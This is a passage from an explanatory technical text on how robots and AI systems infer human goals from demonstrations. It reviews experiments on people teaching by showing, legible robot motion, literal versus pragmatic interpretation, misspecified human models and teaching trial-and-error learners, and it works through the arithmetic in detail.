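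Both groups knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own moves. Ho and colleagues told people in the showing group that another person would watch them and then play on a separate grid, and that the watcher's points would be added to their own bonus. After two people were excluded for missing data, each group had 29 people.

The doing group took efficient routes. The showing group wandered through several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met:

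| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were significant at p < 0.01. The paper reports a t statistic of 2.82 for the last one, but its means and standard errors imply about 5.8; the difference is significant either way.

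Looping makes sense when the observer allows for mistakes, although it is pointless for someone who only wants to reach the goal. Suppose an unnecessary step onto orange is three times as likely if orange is safe as if it is dangerous. An observer who initially gives orange a 50% chance of being safe will raise that to 75% after one such step, 90% after two and 96% after three.

These detours took time but didn't lose the demonstrators any points, because steps carried no penalty and the demonstrators knew which colours to avoid. The two groups earned about the same (p = 0.80). The experiment therefore shows that people will take detours to inform someone, but not that they will give up reward to do it.

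#### What an IRL algorithm learned from the paths

Ho and colleagues gave both sets of paths to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that looks for the tile values that make the observed path most probable. The algorithm assumes that the person is just doing the task, but it still recovered the true values better from showing than from doing, both with people's paths and with model-generated paths. The paper gives the sizes of the errors only in a chart, without a significance test.

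A program produced all the demonstrations in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulated navigation experiment, so this result adds evidence that real people's teaching can help a machine. The people who gave the demonstrations also weren't tailoring their paths to this algorithm. They knew that each colour was worth 0 or −2, while the algorithm considered every value of 0 or below.

### How well the model fits

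The model of showing fitted the showing group's paths better than ordinary planning did, and ordinary planning fitted the doing group better. Adding more randomness to ordinary planning did not make it fit the showing group's paths as well as the model of showing did, so carelessness alone does not explain those paths.

The first model leaves out the demonstrator's own points. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, put them back in. At each step, the demonstrator now receives

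her own points + κ × (the increase in the observer's belief in the true reward function),

where κ sets how much she cares about informing. Suppose that orange and purple are safe, and she has already convinced the observer about orange. Four reward functions remain, so his belief in the true one is 1/4. Stepping on purple would raise it to 1/2, which is worth κ/4 to her. At κ = 8 that is 2 points, as much as she would lose on a dangerous tile.

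In the original data, this model explained people's paths significantly better than ordinary planning did for seven of the eight reward functions in the showing group, but for only one in the doing group.

The κ term rewards a correct belief for its own sake, whereas in an assistance game a correct belief matters only for the reward it leads to. The experiment can't distinguish these two motives, because the instructions described the learner's grid only as separate, and so any colour might have mattered there.

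Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, fitted the same data separately for each person. They measured how much the fit improved when the model included an observer's beliefs, which added three parameters. Three useless parameters would improve this score by about 3 on average. The improvement averaged 3.5 in the doing group and 13.5 in the showing group, where the standard deviation was 8.8. So some people told to show probably behaved much like people who were only doing the task.

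### Risking points to inform someone

*Communication in Action* also describes an experiment in which informative actions could lower the demonstrator's score. Eighty people crossed grids to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Players who moved off a green "jumper" tile sometimes travelled two squares instead of one, which could carry them over a red tile. This happened with probability 3/4 if the jumpers in that round were strong and 1/4 if they were weak. All 80 players knew which kind they had. The 41 people in the showing group also had a partner who watched and then said whether the jumpers were strong or weak. The demonstrator gained 50 points if the partner answered correctly and lost 50 otherwise.

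With strong jumpers, an attempt to jump a red tile fails a quarter of the time and so loses 2.5 points on average, leaving aside any difference in steps. A correct answer from the partner scores 100 points more than a wrong one, so the attempt is worthwhile if it raises his chance of answering correctly by more than 2.5 percentage points.

Someone with weak jumpers who didn't want to lose points would rarely try to jump a red tile, so an observer who understands this can infer from even a failed attempt that the jumpers are strong. An observer who only counts successful jumps would draw the wrong conclusion from the failure.

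Ho and colleagues simulated demonstrators who planned for each kind of observer. Both kinds of demonstrator jumped more than someone just doing the task, but only those planning for an observer who reasons about intentions took more risky jumps.

People in the showing group made 0.71 more jumps per round than people in the doing group, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high (p < 0.0001 for both). These jumps are better evidence that people will accept a likely loss to inform a partner than the coloured tiles are. However, the incentive to inform was large, because the partner's answer was worth twice as much as reaching the goal.

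### What human observers learn

Ho and colleagues tested whether showing helps other people by giving new participants the 464 paths from the coloured-tile experiment. Each person watched one path and judged which colours were safe, winning or losing 5 cents per colour. Half of the observers also read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the colours.

Paths from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5, which would raise an observer's accuracy from 75% to about 82%. Telling observers that their partner was trying to teach them multiplied the odds by only 1.14, which would raise accuracy from 75% to about 77%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the demonstrator's behaviour, and the observer's interpretation added a little.

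The two effects did not interact significantly, so there was no sign that observers lost accuracy by looking for a message in paths that contained none. The next section covers Milli and Dragan's tests with simulated robots as the observers of these paths.

In the jumper experiment, 320 observers watched the demonstrators' rounds. Their odds of answering correctly more than doubled when the demonstrator was showing, but telling them that the demonstrator was showing made no detectable difference (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues suggest that with only two possible answers, observers could gain little more from knowing this.

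Interpretation seems to matter more when an action is odd or ambiguous. *Communication in Action* reanalyses a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult tidying a table put a wooden block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. In one version he first told the child, "Look, watch this". In another he placed the block deliberately but said nothing. The children then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paperclips with them if the adult had spoken first. Three-year-olds showed no such pattern.

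The model explains the result because the action does not help with tidying up. A literal observer treats it as noise, while a pragmatic one assumes the adult did it to show that such blocks are magnetic. Ho and colleagues already knew the results when they fitted the model, so the match shows that the model can account for them but is not an independent test.

### When a robot informs a person

The roles can also be reversed, since a robot may need to show the person working next to it what it is about to do. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if it lets someone who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. Their experiments confirmed that the two can conflict.

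Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for a cup at (3, 4), while another cup stands at (−3, 4). Both cups are 5 units from the start, and an observer initially considers them equally likely targets. He divides each cup's probability by e for every unit that the hand's path so far would add to the shortest route to that cup, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. He gives the right cup 74% after the hand moves 1.25 units straight towards it, but 81% if the hand moves the same distance directly to the right instead. The second path is more legible, but it is about 12% longer and less predictable.

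Exaggerating a motion makes the robot's intent clearer only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) optimise legibility inside a "trust region", which stops the motion from straying too far from what people expect. In their studies with novice users, legibility increased significantly inside the region, but motion outside it confused people, who were significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

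If the hand in the example moved 3 units directly to the right, a formula with only two goals would give the right cup a probability of 96%. A person might instead decide that the robot was reaching for something else or had broken down, which the formula does not account for. The same problem could arise when a person exaggerates too much for a robot.

A robot may also have to convey its whole reward function, so that people can anticipate what it will do in new situations. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, using a simulated self-driving car. Users saw examples of the car's driving and then had to anticipate its behaviour in test situations.

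People don't do IRL exactly, so the examples from which an IRL algorithm would learn most may not be the best ones to show them. An exact learner that saw how much room a car leaves when it passes a cyclist could rule out every reward function that would favour a different gap, while a person may only notice that the car is careful. Huang and colleagues therefore tried several models of approximate human inference, and some of them led the car to choose examples that helped users anticipate its behaviour better.

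The choice of model was crucial. In the 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues add that none of their original candidates fully captured how people extrapolate from examples. An earlier workshop paper, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, found that the examples also need to cover a wide enough range of situations. Ten examples of a car braking behind a slow lorry would teach a passenger little about when the car overtakes.

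### What informative action asks of a person

Someone who only wants to cross the coloured tiles needs to know one reward function and find a good path. To teach optimally, she also has to work out what an observer would expect under the other seven reward functions and compare the beliefs each possible path would produce. In most of the fitted models of showing, paths were at most nine moves long, and on a grid with four directions there are up to 262,144 sequences of nine moves.

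Ho and colleagues acknowledge that planning and reasoning about another mind are both computationally demanding, and they leave open how people combine them. People may use rules of thumb, such as "touch every safe colour" or "do the important part twice", instead of doing the full calculation. Such rules would produce much of the behaviour in the tile experiment, but people relying on them might fail in a task where nobody has a good rule.

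The fitted values of α also suggest that people fall short of optimal teaching. For the showing group, the best-fitting value was 1 for five of the eight reward functions and never more than 20. At α = 1, a person is only twice as likely to choose a path that leaves the observer with twice as much belief in the true reward function. An optimal teacher would choose the best path every time, which Milli and Dragan call unrealistic.

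The teacher's model of the learner can also be wrong, for example if the two don't perceive the same things. *Show or Tell?* (2020) tested this with a cooperative teaching game. Perceptual mismatch hurt teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances. So showing may be a good choice when a person is unsure what a robot can see and the lesson is simple.

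In all of Ho and colleagues' showing conditions, the learner was supposed to be another person. People are used to teaching each other, but they may not know how an AI system learns, or that it is learning at all. A search in October 2026 found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether people adapt their demonstrations, edits or feedback to what an AI system will infer from them. Designers who need to know this about their own users will probably have to test it themselves.

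### How to run the comparison on a product's own users

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, warn engineers that people change their behaviour in response to the system they are working with. Recordings from before a product could learn may therefore be a poor guide to how people will treat it afterwards. A designer can adapt the showing-versus-doing experiment to check:

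1. Choose a task in which the system will have to use what it learns somewhere else. If it only has to repeat the same task, the best demonstration is simply to do the task well, and the two groups will look alike.
2. Make informing expensive enough to matter. If every extra step or edit lowers the user's score or takes up paid time, the experiment can show whether people give up reward to inform the system. With free steps, it can only show that they use free signals.
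3. Assign users at random to two groups, with the same practice and the same private goal. Tell the doing group to earn as much as they can. Tell the showing group the same, and add that the system will learn from their actions and that its later score will count towards theirs. A third group that believes a person is watching would show whether people teach a machine differently.
4. Describe the system as the finished product will describe it. A detailed explanation of its algorithm would test a better-informed user than the real one.
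5. Give every recording to the learning algorithm that the product will use. Measure what each user earned during the demonstration, and what the system earned afterwards on tasks it hadn't seen.
6. Compare the sum of the two scores between the groups. If the showing group's users earn 3 points less but the system earns 5 more, informing pays. If the system earns only 2 more, users are teaching too much or the system is failing to use what they teach.
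7. Look at individuals as well as averages, since a moderate average could come from a few devoted teachers among many people who ignore the system.

The tile experiment found a large difference in colour variety, about 0.86 standard deviations. A designer needs about 23 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 86 per group for an effect half as large. Several recordings from the same user don't count as separate users, so the analysis has to group them by person.

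## Guarding against a wrong assumption about the human

A designer who has to choose between a literal and a pragmatic partner often doesn't know whether users will act informatively. Milli and Dragan ask which choice does less harm when it is wrong. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and tries to learn whether the grass is off limits. It already knows the pavement is fine.

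If the grass is fine too, an isolated human (whom Milli and Dragan call "literal") has no reason to prefer either surface and takes each half of the time. An informative human always takes the grass, to show that it is fine. If the grass is off limits, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 1/2 that the grass is fine, and then sees someone take the pavement:

- A literal partner's belief falls to (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1), which is 1/3.
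- A pragmatic partner's belief falls to 0, because an informative human would have taken the grass if it were fine.

Each partner draws correct inferences when the human acts as it expects. A literal partner watching an informative human stays unsure when it could be certain, but a pragmatic partner can become certain of something false if the human is acting optimally in isolation. More evidence won't correct that error, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of 0.

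### A ranking of the four pairs

A made-up example shows how these errors affect the reward. After watching the human, the robot has to cross the same lawn. Walking on the grass earns 3 if it is allowed and loses 10 if it is not, while taking the pavement earns 0. The robot can also ask first, which reduces its reward by 0.5.

After seeing someone on the grass, both partners walk on it. After seeing someone on the pavement, a literal partner asks, because a 1/3 chance of earning 3 is worth more than 0.5. A pragmatic partner thinks it knows the answer and takes the pavement. The pairs earn on average:

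| | Literal partner | Pragmatic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Informative human | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Isolated human | 1.125 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order in every game with a shared payoff, although some of them may tie. If U(human, partner) is the average reward of a pair, the proof takes three lines:

1. U(informative, pragmatic) ≥ U(informative, literal), because the pragmatic partner is the best response to the informative human.
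2. U(informative, literal) ≥ U(isolated, literal), because the informative human chooses her actions to do better with a literal partner.
3. U(isolated, literal) ≥ U(isolated, pragmatic), because the literal partner is the best response to the isolated human.

The second line requires only that the human do at least as well with a literal partner as an isolated human would. She can teach imperfectly and be irrational in any way that meets this condition.

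Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal partner is safer, since wrongly assuming that the human is informative leads to the worst of the four pairs. But a designer can choose only the partner, and which partner is better depends on the kind of human. The ranking doesn't show how large the differences are or how common each kind of human is.

Let g be the gain from pragmatic interpretation when the human is informative, l the loss when she isn't, and p the chance that she is. Pragmatic interpretation pays if pg > (1 − p)l, which means

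p > l / (g + l).

In the lawn game, g is 0.25 and l is 0.375, so the designer should choose the pragmatic partner only if more than 60% of users are informative. If asking uses up 0.9 instead of 0.5, a literal partner still asks, but g rises to 0.45 and l falls to 0.075, which lowers the threshold to about 14%. The ranking is the same in both versions, so the designer can't choose based on the ranking alone.

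A partner could also allow for both kinds of human when it updates its belief. If it knew p and how each kind behaves, it would be the best response to the mixture, so it would do at least as well as either of the other partners. The main difficulty is building a good enough model of real people.

### The test on human data

Milli and Dragan tested both partners on people's paths from the coloured-tile experiment, in which one group only did the task and another also showed a learner which colours were safe. For each path, a simulated partner picked the reward function it estimated to be most likely out of eight, and its score was the share it got right. The models of the human came from Ho and colleagues' 2018 paper, with the parameters that best fit these same people.

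As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic partner did significantly worse with the doing group than the literal partner did with the showing group. But with the showing group, the literal partner did at least as well as the pragmatic one, though the difference was not significant. On this evidence, a designer could choose the literal partner without losing performance, even if everyone had been asked to teach.

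This contradicts the assumption in the first line of the proof that the pragmatic partner is the best response to the human it meets. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated humans who followed the informative model exactly, the pragmatic partner did better, as expected. Experiments with artificial teachers and learners gave similar results. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), the teacher learned to avoid a demonstration that achieved two goals at once, and a pragmatic learner did best with this teacher. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports that the same pairing did best, and attributes most of the failures with few demonstrations to literal learners or to teachers who weren't trying to be clear. Real people must therefore differ from the informative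 model in a way that affects the result.

Some people who are asked to teach don't do it. When Milli and Dragan fitted an isolated model and an informative model to each person, the isolated model was the better fit for 89.7% of the doing group, but the informative model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the showing group. When they simulated a population in which 70% of people followed the informative model and the rest acted in isolation, the pragmatic partner's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal partner's hardly changed.

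They also tried a model in which a person switches between the two ways of acting from one step to the next. The best fit for the showing group as a whole had people choosing half their steps informatively, and the pragmatic partner was right 97% of the time with simulated people of this kind. But the best fits for individuals varied widely, and accuracy again fell to 90% with people simulated from those fits.

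Even a 1% share of the other model improved the fit a great deal, probably because each model assigns almost no probability to some steps that people take. If the informative model gives a step a probability of 0.0001 and the isolated model gives it 0.3, mixing in 1% of the isolated model makes the step about 30 times as likely.

The mixture doesn't explain the whole result. At 90%, the simulated pragmatic partner was still more accurate than the literal one, so real people must also differ from both models in unidentified ways. Milli and Dragan consider these differences the best reason to choose a literal partner. But they tested only one formula for teaching, on one task. Human observers of the same paths did slightly better when they knew someone was trying to teach them, so looking for an intention to teach can help even where this formula doesn't.

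### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Giving the pragmatic partner a more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily help it infer the reward function. When Milli and Dragan gave it the step-by-step mixture, which predicted the showing group's behaviour much better, its inferences didn't improve. They explain that one model can be better than another at predicting actions from goals but worse at inferring goals from actions.

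They prove this with nine observations. In the terms of the brewing game, suppose a person takes a mug, a cup or a glass depending on whether she wants coffee or tea. The table shows how often she took each one, and the probabilities that two models give:

| | Mug | Cup | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times taken when she wanted coffee | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times taken when she wanted tea | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, if she wants coffee | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
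| Model 1, if she wants tea | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if she wants tea | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts her actions better. The probability of the nine observations is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ under Model 1, which is four times the (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ under Model 2.

A partner infers her goal by starting with even odds and applying Bayes' rule. Both models identify the goal with certainty from a mug or a glass, so only the three cases where she took a cup matter. After a cup, Model 1 assigns 1/2 each to coffee and tea, so the probability it assigns to the true goals in all three cases is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 assigns 2/3 to tea and 1/3 to coffee. She wanted coffee once and tea twice, so Model 2's probability is (1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148, which makes it better at inferring the goal. The paper prints Model 2's figure as (1/3)(2/3)³ ≈ 0.099, which would reverse the claim, but the exponent should be 2 because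 she took a cup for tea only twice.

The example depends on the partner starting with even odds. She wanted tea in six of the nine cases, so that starting belief is too low, and Model 2 does better because its exaggerated link between cups and tea happens to make up for it. If the partner started with a belief of 2/3 in tea, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128. A designer who finds that a poorer model of people gives better inferences should therefore check the starting belief as well.

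The same reversal can happen with a correct prior if a model is good at predicting something irrelevant to the person's goal. Suppose she uses her right hand 99% of the time whatever she wants, and takes a mug 90% of the time when she wants coffee and 10% of the time when she wants tea. A model that includes her hand preference but treats mugs as equally likely for both drinks will predict her actions better than one that includes the mug pattern but not the hand preference, even though her actions give no evidence about her goal under the first model.

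#### Errors that have nothing to do with teaching

A literal partner can also have the wrong model. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who looks only a few steps ahead and goes for a poor reward nearby because she can't see a better one further away. A partner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational over the whole map will conclude that the poor reward is nearly as good as the better one. In the paper's simulations, irrational behaviour harmed the inference much less when the partner knew about it than when the partner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality.

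The partner may also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a shopper who couldn't properly assess the cheaper of two packages and bought the one with flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't know this will learn that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot takes her choice for the worst one available and becomes more confident in the opposite of what she wants. Some of these errors are much less harmful than others, so a designer who can't avoid them all may be able to choose the milder ones.

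*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in games with continuous actions, a small error in the partner's model of the human can cause a large error in the reward it infers. For any set of observations, one can construct a human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward parameter is far from the inferred one. The construction changes her behaviour at precisely the actions the partner observed, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

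They also prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model.

The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it doesn't become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make her choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails. They also assume that enough good data would identify θ uniquely.

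When the assumptions hold, halving the model's error halves the largest possible average error in θ. The actual error could still rise within that limit, so the theorem is compatible with the nine observations above.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The partner had to infer where the pad was. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a partner that assumed expert flying could infer the wrong location. The partner's error fell steadily as the researchers moved its model of the player from an expert towards a policy that imitated these players. So improving the model can help, but the experiment didn't compare people who were teaching with people who weren't.

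### Noisy and biased humans in the cooking game

Milli and Dragan's warning is about people who don't teach. Malik and colleagues also tested people who try to teach but do it imperfectly. They had computed jointly optimal policies for their cooking game with a faster planning update, and then paired the resulting partners with simulated humans who behaved in other ways. With three ingredients and four recipes, the pairs made the right recipe in the following share of games:

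| Actual human | Pragmatic partner, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic partner, expects mistakes | Literal partner, expects no mistakes | Literal partner, expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Informative, some mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Isolated, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Isolated, some mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

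The human's behaviour affected success much more than the partner's interpretation of it did. Averaged over the four partners, the success rate was 94% with an informative human who made no mistakes and 41% with a human who acted as if in isolation and made some mistakes. The choice of partner changed the average success rate by at most about ten percentage points.

With an isolated human who made no mistakes, the pragmatic partner's 74% was four or five points above the result for the literal partner designed for her. Under the ranking, no partner can beat that literal one, but a few hundred simulated games could easily produce a gap this size by chance. When the isolated human did make mistakes, the literal partner that expected them was the best of the four, which matches the ranking.

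In a larger version, Malik and colleagues gave each human one of five levels of consistency, and gave half of them a bias towards waiting, worth 0.25 each time they did nothing. Waiting can be a signal in this game, so these humans could send one without meaning to. Pairs with an informative human still did much better and were less sensitive to mistakes and bias. This supports teaching people to act informatively, which Milli and Dragan also recommend, but it doesn't show that a partner should assume they already do.

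#### A pilot study with people

Malik and colleagues also had 12 people play the cooking game with both kinds of partner. The researchers told participants which partner was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would learn by watching. Each person played one game with each partner at two, three, four and five recipes.

Across all games, the pragmatic partner was only marginally better (p = 0.08). It was significantly better with five recipes, while the two partners did about equally well with fewer. Ten of the 12 people preferred the pragmatic partner. Many said they had behaved similarly with both, and one had chosen ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

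The result conflicts with the tile data, perhaps because a game with two steps and four actions is easier to teach in. But with five recipes there were only 12 games per partner, and ten of the participants had technical backgrounds. The participants also knew what each partner expected, so users of a product that doesn't tell them this may teach less.

### Whether the human can correct the partner

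Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that average performance isn't the only thing that matters. They argue that a pragmatic partner responds more to the human's cues, even if its model of her is inaccurate, and so gives her more control over the result.

In the block-building game, a pragmatic partner can help or hurt an isolated human, who isn't trying to teach it. If the partner's starting belief b in shape A is below 1/3, a literal partner always builds the L, while a pragmatic one builds A after a side placement. An isolated human who wants A always starts at the side, so she gets A from the pragmatic partner. One who wants the L starts at the side half of the time, and the pragmatic partner then wrongly builds A.

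With the payoffs of this game, g is 2b and l is 1 − 3b, so pragmatic interpretation pays on average if the chance of an informative human is above (1 − 3b)/(1 − b):

| Partner's starting belief in A | Chance of an informative human needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 78% |
| 0.01 | 98% |

When A is very unlikely, a side placement is much more likely to come from an isolated human who wants the L than from someone who wants A. A designer who cares only about the average should then choose the literal partner unless nearly everyone is informative. When the probability of A is above 1/3, both partners respond the same way, so the choice makes no difference.

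A human who wants the L and gets the wrong shape from a pragmatic partner can start at the top next time, whereas a human who wants A can't get it from a literal partner, however well she understands that partner. This is a good argument for pragmatic interpretation where the user has time to learn how the partner responds and a mistake does little damage, but it is weaker for a robot that meets each person once. A partner that responds more to deliberate signals will also respond more to accidental ones, as it does on the lawn. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's reply doesn't explain why the pragmatic partner gained nothing from real people's teaching in the tile data.

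### When the human wants something the partner hasn't considered

Both partners assume that the true θ is one of the possibilities in Θ. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when it isn't. In its example, a robot arm is carrying a cup, and a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot does not represent distance from people. Because the push also moved the arm towards the table, the robot infers that she wants the cup lower.

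Keeping a probability for each hypothesis doesn't prevent this, because the probabilities always sum to 1. If an action is a poor way to achieve any of the hypothesised goals, Bayes' rule will still shift probability towards whichever goal explains it least badly.

In a made-up example, a robot considers only two possibilities, that a person wants the cup lower or that she wants it upright, and thinks they are equally likely. If she wants it lower, pushing down is worth 4, pushing the arm away is worth 1 and turning the cup is worth 0. If she wants it upright, turning it is worth 4 and the other two actions are worth 0. If the robot assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 and she pushes the arm away, it becomes 88% sure that she wants the cup lower, even though a Boltzmann-rational person who wanted that would push the arm away only about once in 400 times.

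The robot can guard against this by treating β as unknown too. If it also gives a 50% chance to β = 0, where her actions don't depend on her goal, the same push makes it more than 99% sure that β is 0, and its belief that she wants the cup lower stays at about 50%. A low β here can mean either that she is careless or that the robot's list doesn't contain what she wants.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use joint beliefs about θ and β of this kind. The 2018 version needed a shortcut to respond to pushes in real time, and estimates

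β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features the robot knows about in the same way, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. With k = 7, a push with a squared effort of 10 gives β̂ = 7 if the gentlest equivalent has 9.5, and β̂ = 0.5 if it has 3. The robot turns this estimate into a probability that the push was about something it knows, and learns less when that probability is low.

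Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot didn't know about the feature that needed correcting. The researchers measured regret by how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the desired path. When the robot didn't know the feature, regret was significantly lower with the cautious method than with a method that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001). When it did, regret didn't differ significantly. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the cautious method, but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task didn't differ significantly. The cautious method can keep the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction, but it can't work out what the person wanted.

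A longer list of hypotheses can make the problem harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues (2020) point out that a robot with many hypotheses can usually find one that fits a single action fairly well, and will treat the remaining mismatch as ordinary noise. It may need to observe many varied actions before it can tell that no hypothesis fits them all.

The 2020 method also conflicts with informative action because it assumes that the human doesn't plan for the robot's response, so it may mistake teaching for noise. Someone who loops back and forth over a tile to show that it's safe is wasting steps in the task, and a cautious partner that takes her actions literally could learn less from her just when she is trying hardest to teach. A designer can reduce this risk by comparing each action with both the isolated and the informative model, and having the partner learn less only when neither explains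 the action.

### Checks before choosing an interpretation

Before choosing, a designer can make these checks:

1. List the actions that people are likely to take and work out how each partner would respond. If the responses are the same, as in the block-building game when b is above 1/3, the choice doesn't matter.
2. Simulate all four pairs to estimate g and l, then calculate l/(g + l). Repeat this for different starting beliefs, since the threshold can change a great deal.
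3. Estimate how many real users act informatively, by fitting both models to each person. An instruction to teach is no guarantee, as the 70% in the tile data shows.
4. Choose between models by how well they recover goals that the designer already knows, using people whose data played no part in fitting the models. Accuracy in predicting actions is not enough.
5. Remove the true goal from the partner's list and see whether its confidence falls. Do the same with habits that the model leaves out, such as a tendency to wait.
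6. Check whether someone who understands the partner can get every goal from every plausible starting belief, and how much damage a misunderstanding would do before she could correct it.
7. If the checks disagree or the data are too few, start with a literal partner that can ask questions, and test it against a pragmatic one with real users who know which kind they have.

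## Teaching a partner that learns by trial and error over many rounds

Literal and pragmatic partners both use a model of the human to interpret her actions. Many real systems have no such model and instead try a response, see how much reward it brings, and adjust. Teaching such a partner can take many rounds, and the human may lose reward in each round before results improve.

A small made-up game shows the problem. In each round the human has one of two preferences, θ1 or θ2, with equal probability, and only she knows which. She plays a, which gives a reward of 0.1, or b, which gives none. The partner sees her action and answers x or y. If it answers x under θ1 or y under θ2, both players get a further 1. At the end of the round the partner sees the reward but not her preference.

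Suppose the human always plays a and the partner always answers x. They earn 0.6 per round on average, and neither gains by changing alone, as in the brewing game when she always takes a mug. But they would earn much more if b came to signal θ2:

| | Reward under θ1 | Reward under θ2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a, always x | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| She plays b under θ2, the partner still answers x | 1.1 | 0 | 0.55 |
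| She plays b under θ2, the partner answers it with y | 1.1 | 1 | 1.05 |

The reverse code, in which b signals θ1, would also earn 1.05, but the partner already answers a with x, so using a to signal θ1 is a natural focal point.

Each teaching round under θ2 loses 0.1, and each θ2 round after the partner has learned the code gains 0.9. Teaching for n rounds therefore produces a net gain once more than n/9 of these later rounds have been played. The same comparison of loss and gain applies to a single informative action, except that here the human has to accept repeated losses before she gains anything.

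The size of n depends on how the partner learns. If it usually answers b with x but tries y 5% of the time, the human can expect about 19 failed attempts at playing b. She loses 1.9 in those rounds, which three successful rounds more than make up for. After that, a partner that goes by its average rewards will keep answering b with y. A human who looks only one round ahead never starts teaching, and one who gives up after five attempts has a 77% chance of losing 0.5 and gaining nothing. If the partner never experiments, she shouldn't try to teach it.

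### Demonstrating an option to a learner

For one simple kind of learner, we can work out exactly when teaching is worthwhile. Stone and Kraus (2010), in *To Teach or not to Teach?*, imagine two robots that collect cans from beaches. The old robot can reach two beaches and goes to the one that has yielded more cans per visit so far. Nobody can reprogram it any more. The new robot can also reach a third beach, which has the highest average yield, and it knows the average yield of all three. The robots take turns, and each sees where the other went and how many cans it brought back.

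This is a version of the *bandit problem*, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. The new robot is the teacher. On each turn it can either take the best option, which the learner can't use, or demonstrate an option the learner can use. The learner considers only the payoff from the beach the teacher chose, not the reason for the choice, so a demonstration can fail through bad luck.

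In the first example, the best option gives an average reward of 10. The learner's good option averages 9 and its poor one averages 5. The learner has tried each of its options once and, by chance, got 6 from the good one and 7 from the poor one, so it is about to choose the poor one. Each robot has one turn left.

If the teacher takes the best option, the pair expects 10 + 5 = 15. If it demonstrates the good option and gets more than 8, the learner's average for that option rises above 7 and the learner switches to it. Let η be the probability of this. The pair then expects

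9 + 9η + 5(1 − η) = 14 + 4η,

which is more than 15 if η is above 1/4. Stone and Kraus assume that η is above 1/2, so the pair expects more than 16.

They prove three rules that hold however the payoffs vary:

- The teacher should never demonstrate the learner's worse option.
- It should never demonstrate an option that the learner is about to choose anyway.
- It should not teach while the learner still has an untried option, because this learner always tries those first.

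A short proof shows that the teacher gains nothing by demonstrating an option the learner is about to choose. Suppose the teacher demonstrates that option now, and the learner then makes some choice. The teacher could instead take the best option on its next two turns. Between those turns, the learner would try the demonstrated option by itself. After them, it would have seen the same evidence as before and would make the same choice. The teacher could then follow its original plan one round late. The pair would lose the plan's last round but gain two turns with the best option, and no round has a higher expected reward than those two turns.

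Together, the rules mean that teaching can be worthwhile only when the learner has tried both of its options and thinks the worse one is better.

### How the number of rounds affects teaching

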